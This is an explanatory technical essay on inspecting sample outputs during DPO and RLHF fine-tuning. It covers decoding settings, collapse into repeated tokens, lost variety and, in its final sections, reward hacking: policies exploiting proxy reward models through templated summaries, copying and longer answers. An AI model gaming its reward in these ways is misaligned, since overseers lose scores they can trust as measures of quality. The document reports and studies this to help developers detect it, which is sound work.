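Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries lists Tinker, the cloud training service from Thinking Machines, as having no built-in tracker, so developers who want a sample log have to send the text somewhere themselves. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, the settings reference for an open-source library, groups the generation, evaluation and logging options separately. OpenRLHF has renamed its settings and removed the old names, so launch scripts from earlier releases need rewriting. Because settings and defaults change so often, a sample log is easier to interpret later if it records the library version and the full decoding settings.

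### Length limits and templates

Poorly chosen generation settings can make a good model look faulty. Suppose the limit is 128 new tokens, as in an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, and the reference model's answers run to about 100 tokens. The policy learns during training to explain its reasoning, and by step 2,000 its answers would run to about 160 tokens without the limit. In the log, every reference answer is complete and every policy answer breaks off mid-sentence. A reader comparing the two columns could conclude that training has damaged the policy's ability to finish an answer, when in fact the limit cut the answers short.

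The same mistake can affect the scores. The Hugging Face example includes an optional one-point penalty for answers that reach the limit without an end marker. With that penalty, average reward can fall simply because the answers have become longer.

The length and stop-reason columns strongly suggest that the limit was too low, since the policy's answers all have exactly 128 tokens and all stopped at the limit. But a policy that has lost the ability to end its answers would produce the same entries, so the developer has to generate those answers again with a higher limit to tell which is the case. A low limit can also hide a failure, such as a loop that begins at token 400.

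Training also has a length limit, which can affect the samples indirectly. By default, Hugging Face's DPO trainer cuts each prompt and answer to a combined 1,024 tokens and keeps the beginning. A long answer then loses its ending, including the end marker, so the policy learns nothing from that example about when to stop. This is one possible cause if the policy's long answers tend to run on. The older version of the trainer kept the end of the text by default, which could remove part of the prompt instead.

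A wrong template can produce stranger results. For example, if the prompt is "What color is the sky?" and the program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the policy may continue the question instead of answering it, perhaps by adding "and why does it turn red at sunset?" If the program doesn't stop at the end-of-turn marker, the policy may answer correctly, then write the user's next question, answer that too, and continue to the length limit. Both results look like serious damage from training, but the control usually reveals the mistake because the reference model does the same thing.

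The control does not help if the developer has used the wrong template in both training and sampling. The policy may adapt to the wrong format and write good answers in the log, then do worse in a product that uses the right one. This mistake is easy to make. Hugging Face's trainer applies the chat template automatically to data stored as conversations, but a developer who supplies prompts as plain text has to format them. Thinking Machines makes the conversation format a separate setting. The simplest check is to print the exact text the model receives for one prompt, including markers, and compare it with what the product will send.

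### Greedy and random decoding

The decoding settings determine how the program picks each token from the network's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Random decoding draws a token according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a temperature T:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

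The choice can change what a log seems to show. Suppose the first token of an answer determines whether the policy complies with an unsafe request, and that the probability of a complying token is 5% at the start of training, 45% at step 1,000 and 55% at step 2,000. The table gives the share of samples that would comply.

| Decoding | Start | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
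| Random, T = 0.5 | 0.3% | 40% | 60% |
| Random, T = 1 | 5% | 45% | 55% |

Greedy decoding hides the large change in the first 1,000 steps and makes the small change in the next 1,000 look like a complete reversal. A developer who read only greedy samples would look for the cause in the wrong part of the run.

Still, greedy decoding makes it easier to tell when the model has changed. An unchanged model gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences, so a new answer at the next evaluation means that training has changed something. With random decoding, two answers to the same prompt will differ even if the model hasn't changed. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this, because once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

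Random decoding can also make a model look worse than it will to its users. Suppose that at each step, the tokens that make no sense in context have a combined probability of 0.1%. Over a 300-token answer, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, and one such token can derail the rest of the answer. Many products use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 95%, so their users would rarely see this happen.

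The best settings therefore depend on what the samples are for. To see what users will read, a developer should copy the product's settings. For early warning, plain sampling at T = 1 may be better, because it shows bad text becoming more probable while the product's settings still keep that text out. A developer who does this deliberately gives up some of the resemblance that the second premise requires.

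Random decoding also makes it worthwhile to draw several answers to a prompt. A developer willing to read 40 answers can draw one for each of 40 prompts, which covers more kinds of request, or four for each of 10, which shows how much the answers to one prompt vary. A policy that has been reduced to a single answer for each prompt may look normal to someone who reads only one answer per prompt.

### Which prompts to use

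In *TRL v1.0*, Hugging Face includes samples among the signs that mislead developers. Developers convince themselves that a run is working because loss goes down, reward goes up, and "a few samples look better than before". Hugging Face proposes software that detects problems such as a collapsing policy and warns the developer. But part of the problem is how people compare samples, which is easier to improve.

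If the program picks new prompts at every evaluation, a model can look better just because the batch was easier. Using the same prompts each time removes this source of error and lets a reader see how the answer to one prompt changes over the whole run. But a developer who has changed the training settings five times in response to answers to the same 20 prompts has in effect tuned the model to those prompts, so good answers to them are no longer much evidence of how it will answer others. A reasonable compromise is to keep most of the prompts fixed and add a few new ones each time, along with the reference model's answers to them.

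The source of the prompts limits what a log can show. Held-out preference pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so answers to their prompts show whether the policy has learned the preferences in that dataset, but side effects may appear only on other kinds of prompts. If a developer trains on everyday instructions and logs only answers to everyday instructions, the log will look fine even if the policy has stopped refusing dangerous requests or can no longer write good French. Prompts from outside the training data can catch such changes, but somebody has to guess in advance which abilities are at risk.

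Many preference datasets contain dialogues with several turns, and the easiest way to sample from one is to give the policy everything up to the last answer and let it write that answer. The earlier assistant turns then come from the dataset, and often another model wrote them. This is teacher forcing again, but with whole turns instead of tokens. If the policy would have misunderstood the user's first message, you can't see that in the sample, because the dataset already supplied a good first reply.

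To test how the policy handles its own earlier answers, the program must have it write every assistant turn and must also supply the user's messages. A fixed script requires no extra generation and makes runs comparable, but its second message may make no sense after an unexpected first answer. A second language model can respond to what the policy wrote, but it requires more generation and adds another source of variation.

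Hugging Face's trainer accepts preference data in which the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, and receives a result. Generating text is enough to show which call the policy writes, but the program must also run the tool to show what the policy does with the result.

### The gap between evaluation prompts and real use

Even with the right template and the product's own decoding settings, evaluation prompts may differ from the ones users will send. Users paste in long documents, change their minds halfway through a conversation and ask about things that no dataset covers. A product may also add pages of instructions before the user's first message. A model's short answers to tidy, held-out questions could look excellent even if it fails at much of what users want from it.

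The objection is right about the default set-up, in which the prompts come straight from the preference data, but developers have some ways to narrow the gap. Hugging Face's trainer, like NVIDIA's, accepts several named evaluation sets at once, so a developer can keep a separate set of long documents or unsafe requests alongside the held-out pairs. Developers can test long conversations and tool use, which would slow training, in an offline evaluation of a saved version. Those who already have a product can put its system prompt before every evaluation prompt, and can draw prompts from past conversations if their users have agreed to it. Past conversations are also an imperfect guide, because people ask a better model for harder things.

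How much the remaining gap between evaluation and use matters depends on the failure. In the collapsed Gemma run by Li and colleagues, almost any prompt would have exposed the problem, so the evaluation prompts needed very little resemblance to those in actual use. Much closer resemblance is needed to detect a failure with a specific trigger, such as one that appears only after ten turns, in one language or in reply to one kind of request. Drawing more samples will not help unless the prompts include the trigger.

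Many decisions during a run also require only a comparison. A developer choosing between two saved versions needs to know which one writes better, and can still rank them correctly using prompts that are easier than real ones, unless either version's weaknesses lie mainly in what the prompts leave out. Predicting how often the released model will fail is harder, because the failure rate among the samples will match the rate in use only if the mix of prompts is roughly the same.

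## Degenerate outputs: repetition, word salad and lost variety

The third premise is that people reading the log can recognise the failures that matter. If they can't, good prompts and settings are of little use. Failures of language are the easiest to test this premise on, because a reader doesn't need to know the right answer to see that a model has written the same word 200 times.

A loop is a word, phrase or paragraph that the model keeps repeating, often until it reaches the length limit. Asked for a recipe, the model might write "add the flour and stir, add the flour and stir" and never reach the baking step. Other answers are empty or unfinished because the model writes the end marker after a few words or halfway through a sentence. Word salad is a string of unrelated words, such as "harbour notwithstanding seventeen velvet".

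Loss of variety is harder to see, because each answer may be good on its own. A model that has lost variety will respond to ten requests for a joke with ten versions of the same joke. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions a common complaint that ChatGPT can't come up with more than a handful of jokes.

These failures can have different causes, and a program that detects one of them may miss another completely.

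### Near-perfect ranking, ruined text

The most detailed study of such failures is *ECHO*, by Li and colleagues. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 5,383 lists about driving, each with a prompt and four answers ordered by how serious the physical consequences would be. The loss rewarded the model for giving the best answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other three, the second-best a higher one than the remaining two, and so on.

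After 504 steps (three passes through the data), the model ranked the right answer first in 99.5% of 600 held-out lists. But 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated "textt", a fragment that the untrained model ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary.

Most of the other models Li and colleagues tried also collapsed. They count a run as collapsed if most of its samples are degenerate, or if a single token receives most of the probability that training has moved away from the untrained model's predictions. Of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the original training length. Twelve settled on one token, and the other two cycled through the forms of a single word, "collision" in Qwen2.5-14B and "crash" in Gemma-2-9B.

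The explanation lies in how a model picks a token. At each position, the network computes a final hidden state h, a long list of numbers. The score of a token v is w_v · h, where w_v is the token's stored vector, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states before and after training and split the change at position t into two parts:

h_after − h_before = b + r_t

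Here b is the average change over all positions, which is the shift common to all texts, and r_t is the remainder at position t. The shifts for chosen and rejected answers had similar directions, with a cosine of 0.83 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction).

The shift b therefore changes the score of token v by about w_v · b at every position of every answer. A change that both answers share has little effect on the ranking loss. If w_v · b is large for one token, that token becomes more likely at every position.

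Li and colleagues use a ratio to describe when a token takes over. Let m be the lead in score that the untrained model's most likely token has over "textt" at some position, and let g be the advantage that b gives "textt" over that token. With the shift alone, "textt" becomes the most likely token once g/m exceeds 1. The tokens that took over typically started 17 to 39 points behind, and a gap of 17 makes a token about 24 million times less likely than the leading one. A reader would therefore see little sign of the token for much of the run. But in the runs they tracked closely, the token went from being the most likely at under 10% of the positions they checked to a majority within 100 to 300 steps.

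They also tested whether the shift causes the collapse. When they added b to an untrained model, "textt" dominated the output on every held-out prompt, but random shifts of the same size had no such effect. When they subtracted half of the shift's contribution to the scores from the collapsed model, the share of degenerate answers fell from 100% to 0% on 60 held-out prompts. The repaired model wrote normal text again, but it still didn't use the answer format in its training data, which it had never learned despite its skill at ranking.

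### How hard each loss pushes

Few developers use this loss, so Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs with several other losses. They attribute the differences in the results to how large the margin between the two answers must be before each loss stops widening it.

For a loss of the form −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, the gradient with respect to Δ is proportional to σ(−βΔ). This factor is 0.5 when the lead is zero and falls to 0.0067, about 1% of that value, when βΔ reaches 5. Li and colleagues therefore treat 5/β as the lead at which the loss stops having an effect. Their own loss averages scores per token and uses β = 0.12, so this lead is about 42 per token. For DPO with β = 0.1, it is 50 over the whole answer, or about 0.3 per token given the average answer length of 182 tokens.

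SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages scores per token and uses no reference model, falls in between because it uses a much larger β. The table shows some of the runs, most of which started from the base model. "Win rate" is the share of 300 held-out prompts on which Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, scored the trained model's sample higher than the starting model's.

| Loss | Training length | Lead demanded per token | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Win rate |
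|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, training all weights | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3× | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| Textbook DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| Textbook DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

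The reference model doesn't seem to be what keeps textbook DPO's text intact, since adding one to the per-token loss changed almost nothing.

The first SimPO run produced word salad, and the reward model scored its samples above the base model's on only 7% of prompts. A developer who only counted repetitions would have approved the run, because just 0.7% of samples looped or were nearly empty.

The two runs from a fine-tuned model are closer to normal practice. With the SimPO developers' own settings, the shorter run improved on its starting model. In the longer one, the share of repetitive samples fell to zero and accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75%, but the win rate dropped to 34%. (Nine passes over the same 15,700 pairs is a lot of training, admittedly.)

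For the 17 UltraFeedback runs, all with Llama-2, the rank correlation between accuracy on held-out pairs and win rate was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model, ArmoRM. This doesn't show that learning to rank ruins a model's writing, because much of the correlation reflects the contrast between gentle and aggressive losses. Five runs, three with DPO and two with a strong supervised term in the loss, won about two thirds of their comparisons and had accuracies of 63% or 64%. The other runs had higher accuracies and mostly lost badly. Among the five SimPO runs, accuracy ranged from 67% to 76% while the win rate stayed between 6% and 10%.

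Reward models used as judges are not entirely reliable on degenerate text. In one run that used the per-token loss, the model collapsed to outputting the space character, yet ArmoRM scored its samples above the base model's on 45% of prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2 did so on 24%.

Most of the runs also started from base models without supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues repeated their two main settings with two more random seeds, but their other results come from a single seed. The study is strong evidence that a model can rank well and write nonsense, but it provides little information on how often this happens in ordinary DPO runs.

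### The squeezing effect

DPO may make text repetitive in another way. When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer that was already unlikely, much of the probability moves to whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

It is easiest to see for the choice of a single token. Suppose training takes one step of size η to lower the log-probability of a rejected token r. The scores then change as follows:

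the score of r falls by η(1 − p_r)

the score of every other token j rises by η p_j

When training lowers the score of a rejected token, the scores of the other tokens rise, and the more likely a token already is, the more its score rises. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, and the last is rejected. After one large step, with η = 1, the probabilities are about 69%, 20%, 10% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains about nine percentage points, but less than one of them comes from the rejected token. Almost all of the gain comes from the other two tokens, which were not rejected.

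Other tokens lose more probability when the rejected token was already unlikely. This is common in DPO because another model usually wrote the rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy to tell from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is already small, but training can still push against the rejected answer strongly enough to damage the model.

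Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO runs on small models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Every answer they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the chosen one. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63.

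Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links squeezing to repetition. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show it directly, because they measured probabilities and did not count repetitions in samples. The string they tracked isn't a sample either, because they obtained it by teacher forcing.

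Squeezing also can't explain "textt", which started out as one of the least likely tokens. Squeezing favours what the model already tends to write, so it would be expected to produce stock phrases. The shared shift, however, can promote a token that hardly ever appears in normal text.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning, so that these answers are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. This made the model slightly worse before DPO. After four passes of DPO, however, ChatGPT preferred the model's answers to those of a normally trained model 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

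Removing the push against rejected answers might be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Good answers that are all alike

As probability concentrates on fewer answers, a model may also write the same good answer every time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. A separate network turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and they measured variety as the average distance between these vectors.

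In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, DPO another 23 percentage points and reinforcement learning 5 more, which left about a third. In the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO only 4 points. Comparing with the reference model would have shown only the loss from DPO, because that model had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

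On average, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models. In a story-writing task, the Think model's wording was more varied than the base model's, scoring 0.80 on a measure of distinct phrases, up from 0.23, but its stories were more alike in meaning, with the distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. The individual stories were better, and a model used as a judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

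Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that used to get a sum wrong in five different ways and now gets it right will give more similar answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from the removal of errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, 83% remained.

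Readers miss most of the lost variety when a log has only one answer per prompt. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after reinforcement learning. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 forum posts and measured variety among the summaries of the same post. They also measured variety across posts, using one summary of each. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced variety among summaries of the same post on two of three measures. Variety across posts fell much less, presumably because different posts call for different summaries.

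Taking several samples per prompt helps the reader detect lost variety, since a single sample provides no evidence of it. If a model has k equally likely answers to a prompt, the chance that n samples are all the same is k^(1−n). With four possible answers and four samples, the chance is 1 in 64, so four identical answers are good evidence that the model's choice has narrowed. The reader also needs several answers from the reference model for comparison, since some questions have only one good answer.

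Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety in initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on longer answers. If so, automatic measures of variety may be least reliable on the kind of text most chatbots produce.

### What automatic counters catch

A program can check every sample in a log for signs of these failures. The most common check counts repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens:

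repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

If a model writes "the sky is blue" ten times in a row, the text contains 38 three-word sequences but only four different ones, so the repetition score is 89%. The formula works well for simple loops, but it wrongly flags songs with a chorus and misses text that repeats itself with small changes. Li and colleagues' repetition check marked 0% of samples as degenerate in the Gemma-2-9B run that had collapsed onto forms of "crash". They also describe runs that the check misses because the surface of the text keeps changing, for example when the model continues a file path in code.

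The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. These programs replace a repeated passage with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so a loop shrinks to almost nothing. Unlike the n-gram count, the ratio doesn't require choosing n, and it also rises when a whole paragraph appears twice. A developer can compress several answers to one prompt together to check for shared wording, though this misses paraphrases. Word salad compresses worse than ordinary prose, so the ratio makes it look unusually varied. Tables and code compress well even when nothing is wrong with them. Short texts hardly compress, so the ratio is only comparable between answers of similar length.

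Word salad shows up in a sample's likelihood under the reference model, the average log-probability per token that this frozen model assigns to the policy's text. In the SimPO runs from a fine-tuned model, this average was −1.35 at the standard length and −3.86 at three times that length. Roughly speaking, the fine-tuned model would have generated a typical token of the policy's text one time in four in the first case and one time in 47 in the second.

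The same measure cannot detect loops. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, any language model will predict it again, and Li and colleagues found that samples from their looping runs were quite likely under the base model. The measure can also miss a loss of variety, because a policy that always gives the reference model's most likely answer will score very well. An unusual style will lower the score even if the developer wanted the model to learn it.

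Length and stop reason reveal most empty answers, which can appear even when the developer expects only loops. In some of the longest runs, Li and colleagues added penalties to keep a single token from dominating. The penalties worked, but about half of the displaced probability went to punctuation and premature end markers.

### Can counters replace reading?

For failures that somebody has already described, there is a strong case for relying on these checks instead of reading samples. A program can check 2,000 answers in the time a person takes to read one, and it can detect a rise in loops from 1% to 3% that a reader of 20 answers would almost certainly miss.

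Someone reading the samples would also have missed some of the collapsed runs. In a run with Qwen2.5-0.5B, one token received 94% of the displaced probability, but fewer than 8% of the samples were degenerate. In other cases, Li and colleagues found that the faulty token appeared only after the end of the visible answer, where nobody would look. They detected both problems by measuring probabilities, without any samples.

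But unlike those measurements, the counters described here need text that the policy has written. The objection therefore applies only to whether a person has to read the samples, not to whether they should be generated.

Developers also have to choose the repetition rate that triggers a warning. With greedy decoding, Llama-2-7B repeated itself on 27% of prompts before training, so a 10% threshold would trigger a warning before training began. The quickest way to discover that the threshold is wrong is to read a few of the flagged answers alongside the reference model's answers to the same prompts.

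A counter finds only the problems its designer anticipated. Li and colleagues eventually built a check for samples dominated by forms of one word, but some of their audits predate it, and the evidence for the Gemma-2-9B run is still a count over 12 saved samples. Anyone who read those 12 answers would have spotted the problem within about a minute, without training in linguistics or machine learning.

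The third premise holds for loops, empty answers and word salad, provided that the failure appears in the samples. It holds for lost variety only if the log shows several answers to the same prompt side by side. A developer can run the counters on every answer and spend most of the reading time on the ones they flag, but should also read some answers drawn at random, because the counters won't flag a failure that none of them measures.

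## Reward exploitation: high-scoring text that people did not want

Some answers that people would not want are harder to spot because they are grammatical and on topic, a repetition counter finds nothing, and the average reward is rising. To recognise these failures, a reader needs some idea of what a good answer would have been.

Reward exploitation, more commonly called reward hacking, is text that scores well under the training reward by means the reward's designers did not want. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as occurring when training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true preference, which the score is supposed to represent and nobody can observe directly. Over-optimization is a closely related term that applies to a whole run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a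 regime in which any further increase in the proxy reward (the measurable stand-in) reduces the true reward. A run can contain some exploitation long before that point if most of its answers are still improving.

Suppose the average reward is rising and more answers are bullet lists. If users find lists easier to read, the policy has learned a style they want. If the reward model gives lists high scores even in reply to "What year did the war end?", the policy is exploiting the reward. If a programmer accidentally added a bonus for every line break, the reward contains a coding error. The samples might look the same in all three cases, but the developer should leave the style alone, improve the reward model or fix the code, depending on the cause.

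### A reward with the wrong sign

The best-known coding error of this kind happened at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive, happy way. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy to maximise the reward minus the usual KL penalty.

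While they were reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward r. A policy trained on a flipped reward usually ends up writing incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The combined effect was that the policy looked for the lowest-rated continuations while staying close to natural language, as though it were maximising

−r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

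"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was rewarded for text that labelers would have rated poorly. The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The policy quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after training had finished.

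A chart of the flipped reward would presumably have looked like a successful run, and the text would have passed a check for loops or word salad. Anyone who read two or three samples would have known that something was badly wrong, and people probably did read them. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any labeler stop the run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented the problem. This implies that labelers were seeing the text during training but had no way to act on it. Reading samples overnight is only useful if the reader can pause the run or wake somebody who can.

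The same researchers also report a case in which the code worked as intended. They used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the models had mostly learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the source.

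Copying helps accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written examples. But the researchers had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the problem came from the labels, which the reward model learned correctly.

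### Summaries that share a template

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models on the Reddit task and worked more closely with their labelers. People preferred summaries from one of their main models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original posters' own 61% of the time. To test how far a policy could push the reward before the reward stopped being useful, they also trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' summaries.

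The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more, even though the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from an over-optimized policy next to the human-written ones. The policy's summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The subjects range from gymnastics to old scars, but the summaries follow nearly the same template: all eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", and most describe somebody as acting "stubbornly".

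The summaries are ugly, but each is recognisably about its own post. Each also contains hardly any repetition, so a program that checks one sample at a time for repeated phrases would miss the problem. A reader would see it by the second or third summary. The likelihood of the summaries under the supervised model would also have revealed it. The policy's KL divergence from that model had reached about 250, and the task limited summaries to 48 tokens. At that length, the policy was giving a typical token of its own text about 180 times the probability that the supervised model gave it.

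Automatic metrics can have the same problem as learned reward models. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models.

### True quality falls as the measured reward rises

Drawing such curves with human judges is expensive because each point requires many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with a tenth held out for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track true quality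 (as defined by that model) throughout a run.

The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. Then

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. At first the gold reward grows as the policy moves away, but the b log d term eventually outweighs a. Setting the derivative to zero gives

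a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward is back at its starting level when d = e^(a/b). That is e times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. By then the policy's answers are on average no better than before training, according to the gold model, although the proxy gives them a far higher score.

Larger proxy models delayed the decline in gold reward, and more preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize more. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so its effect was much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

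They also ask why the gold reward declines at all. Random error in the proxy can't explain it in a simple model. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 still brings a true gain of 1. A decline must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the proxy's errors on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, although real answers stop improving at some point. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

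The study's main weakness is that the gold model isn't a person, so it can't reveal errors that come from the labelers, such as a fondness for copied sentences. But the curves agree with what Stiennon and colleagues found with human judges, and the formula for best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues had fitted only to n up to 1,000, predicted results at n = 60,000.

A similar pattern can appear without training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that when one model repeatedly revises its text and another scores each version, the scores can keep rising while the text gets worse.

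Developers in ordinary training runs have no gold reward model, so they see only the rising score from the reward model they train against. Reading samples from several training steps is a crude way to estimate how a gold model's scores would change.

### The same decline under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* acknowledges that reward hacking is not well defined for such methods. The study instead checked whether quality rose and then fell, and found this pattern for DPO and two related losses. To measure quality, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with those in the dataset, for seven values of β.

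The policies least constrained to stay close to the reference model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. A developer who sampled only at the end of the pass would have missed the better model. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

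Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these results when the win rate judged by GPT-4 replaces the gold reward. Its error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fits about as well as the formula. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

### Longer answers as a shortcut

Length is the most thoroughly studied shortcut. A long answer often contains more information, so people have some reason to prefer it, but a reward model can learn to favour length even when it adds no information.

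In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in PPO training came from length. They trained Llama-7B models on long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogues with an assistant (RLCD). Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

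They then grouped the answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Suppose short answers score 0.2 and long ones 0.6, both before and after training. If the share of long answers goes from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.28 to 0.52, although neither short nor long answers have improved.

Only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT remained when answers of similar length were compared, versus 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is somewhat unreliable because answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, leaving few answers to compare. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

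Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the length-trained policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with a real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models and may favour long answers. But length bias can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, it won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length seems to have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

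DPO can exaggerate a small difference in its data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen answers in a widely used set of dialogues averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The policies they trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long, well outside the data's normal range. Reward accuracy and margin would not have shown this, since neither is computed from text the policy generates.

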